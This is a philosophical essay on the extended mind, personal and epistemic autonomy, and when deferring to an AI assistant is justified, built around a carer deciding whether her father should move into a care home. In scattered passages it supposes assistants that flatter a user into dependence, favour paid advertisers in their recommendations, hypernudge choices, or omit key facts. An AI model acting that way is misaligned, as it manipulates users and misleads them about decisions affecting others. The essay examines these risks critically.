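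In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature, and he places today's assistants in that longer history. If he is right, there is nothing unnatural about Ana thinking with a machine. But earlier tools in that history, such as writing and slide rules, did not generate recommendations about decisions like where a father should live.

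Another option, taken by Richard Heersmink's 2015 taxonomy, is to measure degrees of integration instead of looking for a boundary. As Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo summarise it, integration varies along dimensions such as durability, reliability, trust, the flow of information, how transparent the tool is in use, how far the user and tool transform each other, and how closely the tool fits the individual. They credit Kim Sterelny with a similar emphasis on tools tailored to one person rather than interchangeable ones. Measuring degrees suits Ana's uses much better than a single threshold. Her notes score high on nearly every dimension, the calculator function is reliable but not tailored to her, and the recommendation scores low on durability, with an uncertain score for trust.

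But a high degree of integration doesn't always mean that the user is in control. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give the example of a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve their game. The player feels completely at one with the racket even though it is making some of the corrections, so that feeling is much weaker evidence that the player controls the stroke than it would be with an ordinary racket. Individual fit is also weaker evidence of control when the company does the fitting. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine glasses with a built-in AI that whispers the name of a wine just as the wearer is about to order. The wine suits the wearer's taste and the meal, but its maker has paid for the recommendation. Similarly, an assistant with nine months of notes on Ana's father could fit its advice closely to her life while favouring a care-home chain that advertises with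 it.

Oliveira proposes adding a criterion called maintainability. Otto may have had good reason to trust his notebook when he started using it, but the other conditions must keep holding. Oliveira therefore requires the human to keep evaluating the outside resource and to remove it from the system if it stops being reliable, trustworthy or accessible. The human must have the final say, and the AI must have an off switch. Oliveira also recommends that people wait until they understand AI better before joining their minds to it in this way.

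Constant evaluation and automatic endorsement are mostly compatible if they apply to different things, though nobody can accept information without scrutiny and also scrutinise it all the time. Ana can accept each entry in her notes as she reads it, and once a month compare a few of them with the hospital letters. This would improve the notes and the sums. It would help less with the recommendation, because she will decide about her father's move only once, and a monthly check would come too late.

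### Mixed authorship

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that generated content needs its own category. In their opening example, someone at a conference is criticising the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing and can't find the right word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it. The finished sentence expresses an opinion the speaker already held. When a generative system supplies the word, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the process "midtended" cognition, a cross between "intended" and "extended". The system's contribution becomes part of what the person is intentionally creating, and the person keeps some sense of having authored the result.

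They object to the older criteria because these assume that only the human produces anything. A notebook doesn't start new sentences, and although clay's resistance affects the pot, clay doesn't anticipate what the potter wants. Generative AI is more like clay that has begun to shape itself. They don't consider it quite a colleague either, because it isn't an autonomous agent and can't take part in a real social interaction.

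The category applies only when the user's and the assistant's contributions mix in units smaller than a whole sentence, image or email. When someone sends ChatGPT a request and gets back a complete answer, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify the exchange as conversation, so the recommendation in Ana's case is conversational. The message to her brother would be midtended if she typed it herself and the assistant kept finishing her phrases.

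That second way of writing could be harder to judge than a full draft, where Ana at least knows which words she didn't write. If she types "I think Dad would be" and accepts "safer with people around him", she may feel that she has expressed her own view. She may be right, since she might have chosen those words herself with another minute to think. But Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that people also make a suggestion their own through trust, laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. They conclude that a sense of authorship doesn't guarantee that the product is authentically the user's. So the new category describes mixed work well, but it applies whether Ana found the right words or gave up looking for them.

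### Whether a language model can have an extended mind

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model can have an extended mind of its own, with an outside database as its notebook. Ana's question is different, though easy to confuse with this one. They collected 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, and divided the text into searchable passages. When a user asks their chatbot, Digital Andy, a question, an app finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and sends both to an OpenAI model. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model outside information without retraining it.

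Smart and colleagues tried 20 questions with and without the database. Asked "Who is Otto?" with its standard instructions and no database, the model commented on the Germanic origins of the name. With the database, it identified the man with the notebook. But it could also identify him without the database when instructed to answer as Andy Clark, so its training data probably included Clark's work. The researchers don't think this makes the database redundant and so excludes it from an extended system. If Inga used a notebook just as Otto does, it would still guide her actions in the same way, even though she could have remembered the address. The same reasoning supports counting Ana's notes as part of an extended system, even though she could probably list her father's falls without them.

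Their verdict on Digital Andy is nevertheless negative. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the app searches the database and gives the model the results without the model deciding to search. The model could as easily be part of the app's extended system as the app could be part of the model's. The authors disagree about how much this matters, and the paper gives the lead author's view. They also expect the problem to disappear with newer models that decide for themselves when to search, as many assistants now do.

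None of this settles whether an assistant extends its user's mind, but it does suggest asking who started the process. Ana opened her notes and asked for the recommendation, so on this point she resembles Otto. If the assistant had messaged her unprompted to say it was time to consider a care home, she would be more like Digital Andy, receiving information that something else had selected. Even so, starting a process is a weak form of control, since Elsa also started hers when she gave the demon a free hand.

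### Objections to the extended mind

Some philosophers reject the criteria entirely because they think nothing outside the body is part of the mind. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of the "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that something is part of a mind from the fact that it interacts closely with one. For example, a pencil doesn't think just because a mathematician uses it to write "2 + 2 = 4".

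Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher reply in *Cognitive Spread* that nobody argues like that. On their reading, the claim is that the person and the object make up a larger system because the object does the same work as an accepted part of the mind. The pencil fails this test because the mathematician has already worked out the answer and is only recording it. When someone multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper, however, the positions of the written figures are part of how they reach the answer.

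Their distinction helps with Ana's message. If she has made up her mind and knows her reasons, the draft only records them, like a pencil used to write "2 + 2 = 4". If she discovers what she thinks by crossing out sentences in the draft, the writing is part of her thinking. Oddly, this means the draft counts as part of her mind only when it might also have changed what she thinks.

Robert Rupert objects that outside resources have a different psychological profile from ordinary human cognition. Chalmers answers that requiring all cognition to work as human brains do would be chauvinism. His answer seems fair if the question is whether a machine's processing could be cognition at all. But it doesn't help show that the processing is Ana's, which becomes less obvious the more an assistant resembles a separate thinker.

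Chalmers thinks the strongest objection by far is that the mind is whatever lies between perception and action. Otto has to see his notebook and Ana has to read her screen, so both would be outside it. Chalmers's best reply is that this boundary is worth giving up, even if that means revising ordinary ideas, because a belief stored in a notebook can explain behaviour much as a belief in the head does. He doesn't think the objection is decisive, but he admits to some doubts about the extended-mind thesis.

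A more modest position is that tools scaffold thinking without becoming part of it. Oliveira quotes a weak version of extended cognition that requires little more than this, namely that people use aids such as glasses, thermometers and computers to produce cognitive results. The modest position would be enough for most of what Ana needs to know. Her notes leave the weighing to her whether they are part of her memory or only an excellent support for it, while a recommendation that she adopts without reading does not.

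The stronger view does matter if Ana loses her notes. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On this view, a company that deleted Ana's notes would damage her memory, and anyone who tested her skill without them would be testing someone missing part of her mind. In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold raised a different concern about AI "extenders", that users' own abilities might atrophy.

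### Whose judgement it is

Suppose Ana had no assistant, and the thought "he should go into the care home" simply occurred to her while she was washing up. The thought would be in her mind, but that wouldn't show that she had judged the matter. She might act on it without considering her father's wish, or she might spend a week arguing with it. The parity argument can at most give the assistant's recommendation the same standing as that thought, so it can't show that she has judged the matter either.

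Clark and Chalmers's accountant example raises the same difficulty. A client may rely on her accountant so completely that she counts as believing she owes a certain amount of tax, though she has never seen the figure. But the accountant decided which expenses to claim. If that judgement was the accountant's even though the client holds the belief, then a high score on the criteria is compatible with delegated judgement.

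The recommendation scores badly on the extended-mind criteria, but that is no reason for Ana to avoid it. Something can support her judgement without being part of her mind. Her blunt friend and a hospital leaflet can both do this, perhaps more easily because she doesn't mistake what they tell her for something she already thought.

Adams and Maher come closer to the question of whose judgement it is. They propose that thinking spreads across a person and an object only if the whole system takes responsibility for what its symbols mean, which involves a kind of self-criticism. If Ana sees that her notes put a fall on a day when her father was staying with her, she corrects the entry. The recommendation needs a different kind of criticism, and someone has to ask whether it gives her father's wish enough weight. She can ask the assistant to do this, and it may produce a thoughtful revision,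 but someone then has to decide whether the revision is better. Adams and Maher's condition is controversial as a theory of the mind, but it gives us a more useful question to ask Ana than the four criteria do, because it concerns what she does with an answer after reading it.

Gertler describes twins, Otto and Ingo, who both have Alzheimer's disease and share one notebook. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, it holds Ingo's too, and the two minds overlap. Gertler finds this deeply troubling, since people seem to have a kind of access to their own minds that no one else has. Clark and Chalmers appear willing to accept the overlap. Ana and her brother could share her notes in the same way. The file would then hold each sibling's belief that their father fell three times, though they could still disagree about whether he should move.

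## Ask whether the user still governs the reliance

Ana has the last word on her father's move, but that doesn't show that she governs her use of the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that everyone who acts has this kind of authority. Only Ana can form her intentions, so she has to treat her own judgement about what to do as final, even when she judges only that she should take someone's advice. A person can have this authority over her choices while something else controls them, just as a political leader can hold office without having power.

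A person is autonomous when she governs her beliefs and choices by values and reasons she accepts as her own. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but disagree about why. Each of their main accounts suggests a different question to ask about Ana's reliance on the assistant, but none covers every way she could lose control of that reliance.

### Does she endorse it?

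In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from simpler agents because they have desires about their desires. A smoker can crave a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. On Frankfurt's account, she governs herself when she acts on a desire that she wants to be moved by. Gerald Dworkin's version adds the condition that nobody manipulated her into wanting this. These accounts are called hierarchical because they give the higher desire authority over the lower one. They rest on the idea that people act in spite of themselves when they are moved by a desire they reject, but not when they endorse it.

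Ana would probably endorse asking for the list of considerations, because she was afraid of missing something. She would also endorse following the assistant's recommendation if she had deliberately let it choose, but if she drifted into following it late at night, she may well reject that reliance the next morning. So the hierarchical test separates chosen delegation from drift, at least when Ana looks back honestly.

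But endorsement can be too easy a test to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on a strict version of the account, an addict who doesn't object to her addiction governs herself, wherever her approval came from. Suppose Ana asks the assistant about her father every evening, and it praises her each time for checking. By winter, that praise has led her to sincerely endorse consulting it about everything.

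*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* predicts such a state, which it calls "preference inversion", in which people come to experience their dependence as a preference rather than a loss. The prediction is theoretical, and the paper describes the evidence that unused abilities decay as "convergent rather than conclusive". Even so, the possibility of such a state counts against using endorsement as the only test. Dworkin's extra requirement would exclude the flattered Ana, but someone then has to decide which influences are manipulative, and her endorsement can't settle that.

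### Would she accept how it arose?

John Christman holds that, roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed, as long as nothing distorts the reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him among philosophers who tie autonomy to a person's ability to evaluate and adjust her motives in light of everything else she believes and wants. They argue that if indoctrination had deprived someone of the ability to question her own attitudes, her "programmers" would govern her. A person can be wrong about some things and still be autonomous, as long as she can reconsider them.

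One could apply this to Ana by showing her the log of her conversations since the spring. She might have no complaint about the list. She might feel differently about the recommendation if she asked for it late one night because nobody else was awake, and never decided to settle the matter this way. If that history dismays her, the reliance is not fully her own on Christman's account, even if she still likes the answer. The flattered Ana would probably object too, once she saw how the nightly praise had affected her.

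The historical test works less well for people who have never relied on anything else. Imagine a man of 30 who has taken every decision to an assistant since he was eight. He is untroubled when shown this history, as most people are about having learned their manners from their parents. But he developed his habits of reflection along with his reliance, so it is hard to say whether those habits are distorted or just his. Ana would have a smaller version of the same problem if she asked the assistant whether she was relying on it too much.

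### Would she change course?

On reasons-responsive accounts, such as Susan Wolf's or John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's, people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. One argument for this is that doing something very badly, including governing oneself, can amount to not doing it. Another argument is based on the person's own commitments. For example, Ana wants to do only what she has good reason to do for her father. If his blood-pressure tablet caused his falls and she moves him because she can't take in that fact, then in one sense she has not authorised the move.

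This is the easiest account to turn into a test, because one can change a fact and see what happens. Suppose the neighbour who calls in every morning offers to sleep at the house. Ana will add the offer to the list and think again if she used the list as a prompt, but she may not see why the offer matters if she took the list as complete. With the recommendation, much depends on whether she remembers its reasons or only its conclusion. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, credits Philip Nickel with this point. Someone who gets a bare instruction from a moral guru can't adapt it when the situation changes, and someone who once memorised that egg yolks are unhealthy will go on believing it after nutritionists have changed their minds.

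Now suppose Ana reports every new fact to the assistant and does whatever it recommends. When the neighbour makes the offer, she arranges carers at home. When her father falls a fourth time, she rings the care home. Her conduct responds to reasons, perhaps better than it did when she decided for herself, but she isn't weighing any of them. The natural fix is to require that the response to reasons be her own, but whether it is her own is the question the test was supposed to answer.

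### Dependence and power

Relational accounts start from the fact that nobody becomes self-governing alone. Other people can undermine someone's autonomy by preventing her from developing the self-respect or self-trust she needs to form her own views. *A relational account of intellectual autonomy* applies this to belief, arguing that thinking for oneself requires a sense of being an equal member of the community in which people exchange reasons and knowledge. The philosophers Carter and Levy go further in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, holding that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools. On this view, Ana's dependence on the assistant should be judged by how it affects her standing, since dependence is not itself an objection.

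The list might improve the daughter's standing. If she felt intimidated at her father's last hospital appointment, she could go to the next one with four good questions. The recommendation might damage her standing if she began to think that her opinion hardly counts beside that of a system trained on more medicine than she could read. Her father's standing matters too, because he is an adult with a claim to run his own life. A list on which his wish is one of four items could weaken his position while strengthening hers.

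However, self-trust is an unreliable sign of autonomy. Some carers think little of their own opinions but still read everything, weigh it carefully and decide well. It seems wrong, and slightly insulting, to deny that they govern themselves. And a very confident person can follow a paid recommendation without noticing.

Paid recommendations raise the question of who has power over the user. *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (Danaher, 2018) examined this for the generation of Siri and Google Assistant. It used the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for an autonomous choice: a rationale the chooser can understand, an adequate range of valuable options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Danaher thinks assistants can help with options, because people choosing films or books face far too many. He worries more about manipulation, and discusses what the legal scholar Karen Yeung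 calls hypernudging, in which a system keeps adjusting how it presents choices as it learns from a person's past behaviour.

Even so, Danaher doubts that this is a new kind of threat. Nobody forms their preferences entirely on their own, and for centuries the Church shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans more closely than any technology company does. Users can also refuse to follow an assistant, or stop using it. He suggests avoiding an assistant when the options are few and the company's motives or power are abhorrent. He sees little to fear in the opposite case, and mixed cases call for judgement.

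Ana has only two options, so filtering them would barely help her. She would gain more from an assistant that suggested stair rails and a pendant alarm than from one that ranked the care home above paid carers. A narrow choice can also change what people want, and if Ana sees only two possibilities for long enough, she may stop wishing for a third. Jon Elster illustrated this with the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he doesn't care for them.

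Danaher's reassurance about refusing also fits Ana's case badly. He argues that people can rely on their own judgement to veto an assistant's influence, because nobody else can tell them whether a choice has made them happy. That is reasonable for films, but Ana is choosing for her father, and he is the one who will find out whether the choice has made him happy.

### Delegating and still governing

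Suppose Ana hires a lawyer to draw up a document that lets her manage her father's money. She can't draft it herself and doesn't want to learn. She keeps her autonomy because the decision to delegate is hers and serves a purpose she chose. Nguyen calls this delegational autonomy, in contrast to direct autonomy, which means understanding the reasons for oneself. Nobody can have complete direct autonomy in a world with experts. The failure to avoid is intellectual servility, which means accepting a claim to authority without further reflection.

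Danaher makes a similar allowance for assistants. In his view, a user who follows a recommendation without understanding it may still understand why she defers to it, and he sees a serious problem only if the deference becomes completely automatic. This standard is generous, because "it's usually right" is an understandable reason to defer. That reason is enough for choosing a restaurant, but it doesn't settle whether Ana has kept enough control over a decision about her father. To keep that control, she has to keep setting the aim, be able to take the task back, and have some way of noticing when it has gone wrong.

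The lawyer drafts the document but doesn't decide whether Ana ought to control her father's money. When Ana asks the assistant which option is "better", she leaves open what would make it better, and for whom. She would set more of the goal herself if she asked which option would keep him at home longest without a serious risk of another bad fall, though she would then have to decide what counts as serious.

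Elijah Millgram, whose work Nguyen discusses, raises the stricter condition that delegation preserves autonomy when the other person would reason as you would. Nguyen imagines mental copies of oneself that go away, think, and report only their conclusions. Trusting them would be like trusting one's past self. For example, Nguyen rejected Hegelianism over a decade ago and can't remember the details of the argument, but doesn't feel any less autonomous for it. But Nguyen trusts an accountant precisely because the accountant does not think like Nguyen, who is "lousy at accounting".

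Ana needs both better reasoning than her own about the risk of another fall and reasoning from her values, or her father's, about how much his wish should count. The recommendation combines the two, so she can't accept the risk estimate and reject the weight given to his wish unless she asks for them separately.

Nothing obliges her to follow the assistant, so she can take the task back whenever she likes. In practice, how much she can undo depends on what she has already done. If she sells her father's house to pay the fees, changing her mind about the assistant won't bring it back. A trial stay keeps the decision open for longer.

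Noticing failure is harder. Nguyen uses the term "litmus test" for a sign of success that a non-expert can recognise. Anyone can test someone who claims to be an expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe. Few passengers can judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. People who trust one field can also extend that trust to another, for instance from nuclear engineering to the physics it depends on. Ana can check the lawyer's document by seeing whether the bank accepts it, but she has no such test for the recommendation. If her father is miserable after three months, she has evidence against the move, but she still doesn't know how he would have fared at home.

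Buijsman and colleagues identify the same gap in their study of decision support in medicine, finance and education. They argue that people lose autonomy within a particular field when they lack reliable indicators of failure and when their values may shift without their knowing it. Ana's values could shift even if she never received a bad answer. After months of advice that puts safety first, she might start to put safety first herself, and nothing would alert her to the change.

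### Owning a belief

The tests so far have mostly concerned what Ana does, while epistemic autonomy concerns what she believes. Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, argues that a good thinker should rely on other people and on technology to gain knowledge, up to the point where she would lose the capacity to direct her own thinking. If she refused all help, she could not learn most of what there is to know.

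In his later book, *Autonomous Knowledge*, Carter argues that knowledge itself requires autonomy. According to Chris Tweedt's review, the argument builds on Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp, who is unaware that a device in his head gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Most philosophers agree that he doesn't know the temperature. Carter strengthens the case by having the device also supply good reasons and then rearrange the rest of Truetemp's thinking to fit. Carter still denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, even if he agreed to the implant, because the device bypassed Truetemp's own abilities.

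Under the exact condition, a belief fails to be autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive abilities and, as a result, she can't easily enough give it up. For example, Ann and Beth both believe that Tiro was Cicero's scribe. Ann read it in a book, while scientists brainwashed Beth into believing it, so only Ann knows it. Tweedt objects to the requirement that the belief be hard to give up, because a device could be built to make Truetemp drop his beliefs whenever he met good evidence against them, and the beliefs would then count as autonomous. Tweedt would keep only the requirement about how the belief arose.

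Ana's belief that her father should move easily passes Carter's condition, because she read and understood the recommendation, as Ann did her book, and could drop the belief tomorrow. The belief passes even if she adopted it without weighing anything. Carter's condition was designed for implants and brainwashing, and it is too weak to detect delegated judgement.

Carter's account of know-how comes closer, because it requires people to own the process that produces their actions. They must reasonably see themselves as the source of the results and as fair targets for praise or blame. But the Ana who reports every new fact to the assistant can meet this requirement. She thinks of the decision as hers and expects her brother to hold her to it. Tweedt objects that an implant could produce such attitudes in Truetemp. In Ana, the ordinary habit of taking credit for one's decisions is enough to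 produce them.

Carter's book also describes evidence that a person's belief is not really her own, as when an FBI official tells a man that his memory is an implant from an experiment. Ana could use this kind of evidence. Suppose she discovers that a care-home chain pays the assistant's developer for recommendations. She now has a reason to reopen the question, even though she has learned nothing new about the home.

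### Cognitive sovereignty

Konigsberg (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty*, argues that older ideas of intellectual autonomy were designed for pressures a person can see coming, such as propaganda and conformity. An assistant's answer comes at the user's own request, fits her situation and may sound like her, so she experiences it as help or as her own thought. Konigsberg therefore proposes a capacity made up of three abilities: to notice when a system is doing her reasoning for her, to stay engaged in how her judgements form, and to tell a conclusion she reached from one she absorbed and approved afterwards.

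A month later, one could test the last of these by showing Ana the message to her brother and asking which reasons she had thought of before she read the draft. Konigsberg accepts that adopting an AI's reasoning can be rational when the user is competent to evaluate it, understands the system's limits and adopts it deliberately. Konigsberg objects to people doing so by default.

The extended-mind thesis raises an obvious objection. If the assistant is part of Ana's mind, its conclusions are hers and it hasn't displaced her. One of Konigsberg's three answers is that the parity argument doesn't extend to a system that produces new arguments. This is a persuasive reason not to treat a recommendation like Otto's notebook, but it is less persuasive against the thesis in general, which also covers processing such as rotating shapes in Tetris.

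Konigsberg also argues that AI scores badly on transparency, one of the dimensions in Heersmink's taxonomy of integration, because users can't see how it reached its output. But a tool can be transparent in use even if its user can't see how it works. People hardly notice a familiar pair of glasses, whatever they know about optics, and Inga can't inspect how her own memory produces 53rd Street.

The third answer is the most important to Konigsberg. Even if thinking with AI is extended cognition, one can still ask who authored the conclusion and whether the person could have reached it without the tool. The second question is worth asking, but its answer doesn't settle the first. Konigsberg says that someone with a notebook keeps the underlying capacity for memory, but Otto is losing his, and he still decides what to write down and when to look. Ana could have weighed her father's wish against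 his safety without help, but she didn't on the night she adopted the recommendation.

Konigsberg admits that part of cognitive sovereignty is noticing when one is losing it, so the people who have lost the most may be the least able to report the loss. Asking Ana how much of the thinking she did will therefore work best when she did most of it.

### Responsibility

If a tool can strengthen or weaken someone's control over her choices, it might also change whether she is responsible for them. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) examines this for "AI-extenders", devices that carry out part of a person's thinking without being agents themselves. It uses three conditions for moral agency. The person must be able to choose freely, to deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and to act on that deliberation.

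Their invented cases include one device that supports its user's agency and two that weaken it. Riku can't recognise other people's emotions, so he often doesn't notice when he has upset someone. A smart helmet that reads faces and voices lets him take their feelings into account, and he becomes responsible for his behaviour in situations where he wasn't before. Reko is a busy father who lets an app plan his days, until his choices come from the app and he no longer feels in charge. Sari buys a "moral enhancer" to spare herself hard decisions. She keeps doing the right thing for a while but loses her motivation, because the prompts don't feel like her own. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that we can't judge people like Reko and Sari as we did before, though much depends on whether they chose the device knowing the risks. Some of the responsibility may lie with the device's designer.

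Riku and his helmet together make up the moral agent, whereas Reko is a moral agent whom his app obstructs. This seems to count a device as part of the person when it helps and as something external when it harms. Telakivi and colleagues reply that what makes up a thinking system and what makes up an agent are different questions. If certain capacities make someone a moral agent, whatever provides them belongs to the agent, and whatever suppresses them doesn't. The reply is coherent, but it requires judging a device's effect on the person before deciding whether it is part of that person.

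Ana meets all three conditions throughout. She was able to deliberate about her father, whether or not she did. So on this account, as on Hieronymi's, she is responsible for the move however she reached the decision, though she can't claim quite the same credit for it. Danaher describes a man who tells his partner that he did the vacuuming when a robot did it. The man is responsible for little more than buying the robot.

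People whose abilities have weakened are a harder case. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* proposes that full responsibility should return to a person only after someone has shown that she has regained the capacity to decide. Until then, she shares it with the developers, the organisations that deploy the system and the bodies that authorised it. If a social worker has followed an assistant's assessments for three years and her manager now tells her to overrule the assistant when necessary, her signature on the form would not make her solely responsible for the next mistake.

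### Integration is a different question

The extended-mind criteria measure how closely a resource is integrated into someone's thinking, while the tests in this section check whether she governs her reliance on it. A use can pass either set without passing the other.

| | User governs the reliance | User does not govern it |
|---|---|---|
| **Closely integrated** | Ana's notes, which she writes, consults and corrects | The flattered Ana, who asks every evening and accepts every answer |
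| **Not closely integrated** | The lawyer, or letting the assistant pick between two homes she has visited | One late-night recommendation, adopted when she meant to think it over |

Carter's work shows how easily the two questions can be confused. The 2017 paper attributes the loss of autonomy in some kinds of cognitive enhancement to a lack of integration, which suggests that closer integration would help. In the later book, Truetemp lacks autonomy even if his device is thoroughly integrated. But as Tweedt points out, Carter also accepts in the book that people can gain know-how through an implant once they have had time to learn when it misfires and adjust for it. With time and practice, users could therefore come to govern some integrated tools, such as Ana's notes.

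Integration may even make control harder to keep. In *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, Carter (2020) argues that offloading creates radically new ways to manipulate people's thoughts. If Ana trusts a file as she trusts her memory, anyone who can alter the file can change what she believes without having to persuade her. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink discuss manipulation and agency on the assumption that such tools can be part of the mind. Telakivi and colleagues report, however, that the three think the largest questions about autonomy and responsibility are the same whether or not a tool is classified that way. Ana can therefore ask who else can edit the file without first settling whether it is part of her mind.

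## Decide whether deferring is justified, including on moral questions

Ana can control how she relies on the assistant and still let it settle a question for her, and sometimes she should. If a pharmacist tells her that two of her father's tablets shouldn't be taken together, she would be foolish to insist on her own view.

Deferring is narrower than taking advice. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, counts a belief as deferential only if the person still holds it because someone else does. If the assistant mentions that loneliness could harm Ana's father and she comes to see why, she hasn't deferred, because she now has her own reasons for the belief that the assistant prompted. She has deferred if the only reason she could give her brother is that the assistant said so.

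### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer is the normal justification thesis. As *The Service Conception* states it, authority is justified when a person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by not following it. The pharmacist passes this test because Ana already has reason to stop her father fainting, and she will do that more reliably by following the pharmacist than by reading the leaflets herself.

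Raz adds a pre-emption thesis, which holds that a legitimate directive replaces the person's own judgement about what to do. Ana follows the pharmacist's instruction instead of weighing it alongside her other reasons.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for giving them authority. For example, a neighbour who manages money better than Ana has no right to give her orders. The objection matters less for an assistant, because Ana doesn't owe it obedience and is only deciding whether to believe it.

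Linda Zagzebski extended both of Raz's theses to belief in 2012. According to Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Zagzebski thinks a person may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that adopting their belief is more likely to give her the truth than working it out herself. In a second version, she must judge that the belief is more likely to survive her own reflection. The authority's belief then replaces her other reasons, though she needn't forget them. A driver who stops at a red light still knows she is late but doesn't weigh her lateness against the light. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, so her view doesn't exclude an assistant merely because it is a machine.

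The main argument for pre-emption concerns track records. Suppose Ana gets 60% of some type of yes-or-no question right, an authority gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 44 questions in every 100, and the authority will be right on 32 of those. If Ana always follows the authority, she will be right 80% of the time, but if she sticks to her own view in a random quarter of the disagreements, that falls to 75%. Raz concludes that she can match the authority only by letting its judgement replace hers altogether.

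Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats do better than people. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one flashes the rest of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 63% of the time.

### Noticing a bad authority

Lackey objects that pre-emption takes away the evidence people need to recognise a bad authority. She imagines someone who treats a pastor as an authority on morals and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. Everything the listener knows about men and women should make the claim sound outrageous. But if the pastor's word has replaced all the listener's other reasons, the listener has no grounds for rejecting the claim.

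Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can defeat the belief that someone is an authority. A patient whose doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour would stop trusting the doctor. Lackey answers that the patient can do this only by comparing the prescription with what she already knows about pills, which is weighing evidence.

Lackey seems right, and Ana's case shows why it matters. Ana knows that a blood-pressure tablet made her father dizzy, but the assistant's summary left the tablet out. If she sets aside what she knows when she reads the recommendation, she can't notice that it is based on an incomplete account of his year.

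Lackey also rejects the track-record argument, because someone who follows an authority except when she knows it is wrong will do better than someone who always follows it. In the example above, Ana would gain by overruling the authority mainly on the 12 questions in 100 where she is right and it is wrong, and would lose by overruling it whenever she felt strongly. Lackey's policy is therefore better in principle, but it helps only people who can tell when they are right and the authority is wrong.

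Raz's argument assumes that the person has no other relevant information, which is often false. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, said 5,500 feet was enough, and took off without explaining. Bocheński couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Ana is better placed, because she can tell the assistant about the dizziness and see whether its answer changes.

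Thomas Grundmann, whose reply Jäger reports, thinks laypeople can recognize a bad authority by noticing that other authorities disagree, that the argument contains a logical mistake, or that the claim implies something false in another field. Ana could take the summary to her father's doctor, who might ask about the tablet. She probably wouldn't find the gap by looking for logical mistakes, since the summary contains none.

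Lackey would treat every expert as an adviser whose word is evidence to weigh, as jurors treat expert witnesses. Jäger takes a middle position, that pre-emption can be appropriate when a person is clueless and knows the authority is highly reliable. This fits the pharmacist, because Ana has no evidence of her own about how the two tablets interact, but not the recommendation, about which she has plenty.

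Treating the assistant as an adviser creates a new difficulty, because the qualities people can recognise in a good adviser are poor evidence that an assistant is reliable. Lackey says that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains things clearly, listens well and is open-minded. These are reasonable things to look for in a hospital's ethics consultant, but an assistant can be clear and patient whether or not it is right.

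### What a user has to know

An assistant could be right about every care home in the country, and Ana could still have no way to find that out. Raz's theory wouldn't justify her deference then, because it requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, as Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Placani uses this condition to criticise the theory, but the condition does identify what Ana is missing.

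In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) divide what she needs to know into competence and alignment. A competent assistant can do what it is supposed to do, and an aligned one fits the user's values and interests. An assistant trained on a forum where amateurs discuss their illnesses might give convincing but unsafe medical advice. A travel assistant might be excellent at booking holidays but favour airlines that have paid for access to its users. Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, apply both tests to the developer as well as the assistant, because a company's need for profit can conflict with its users' interests.

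Manzini and colleagues also distinguish trust from confidence. A patient who knows nothing about her doctor's motives can still be confident in the doctor because of professional norms, certification and the law. They want similar evidence about assistants, from the system's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight. This is sensible, since Ana can't inspect any of these herself. But a certificate would apply to the assistant in general, and she needs to know whether to believe what the assistant says about her father.

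A pharmacist's competence on one question is usually a good guide to their competence on the next, so general evidence is enough. An assistant is harder to predict. According to Manzini and colleagues, AI systems are complex and opaque, and some of their surprising behaviours stay unknown until someone gives them a new kind of input. Updates can also change an assistant's abilities, so experience with an older version may mislead users. Months of correct sums therefore give Ana little evidence that the assistant is good at estimating her father's risk of another fall.

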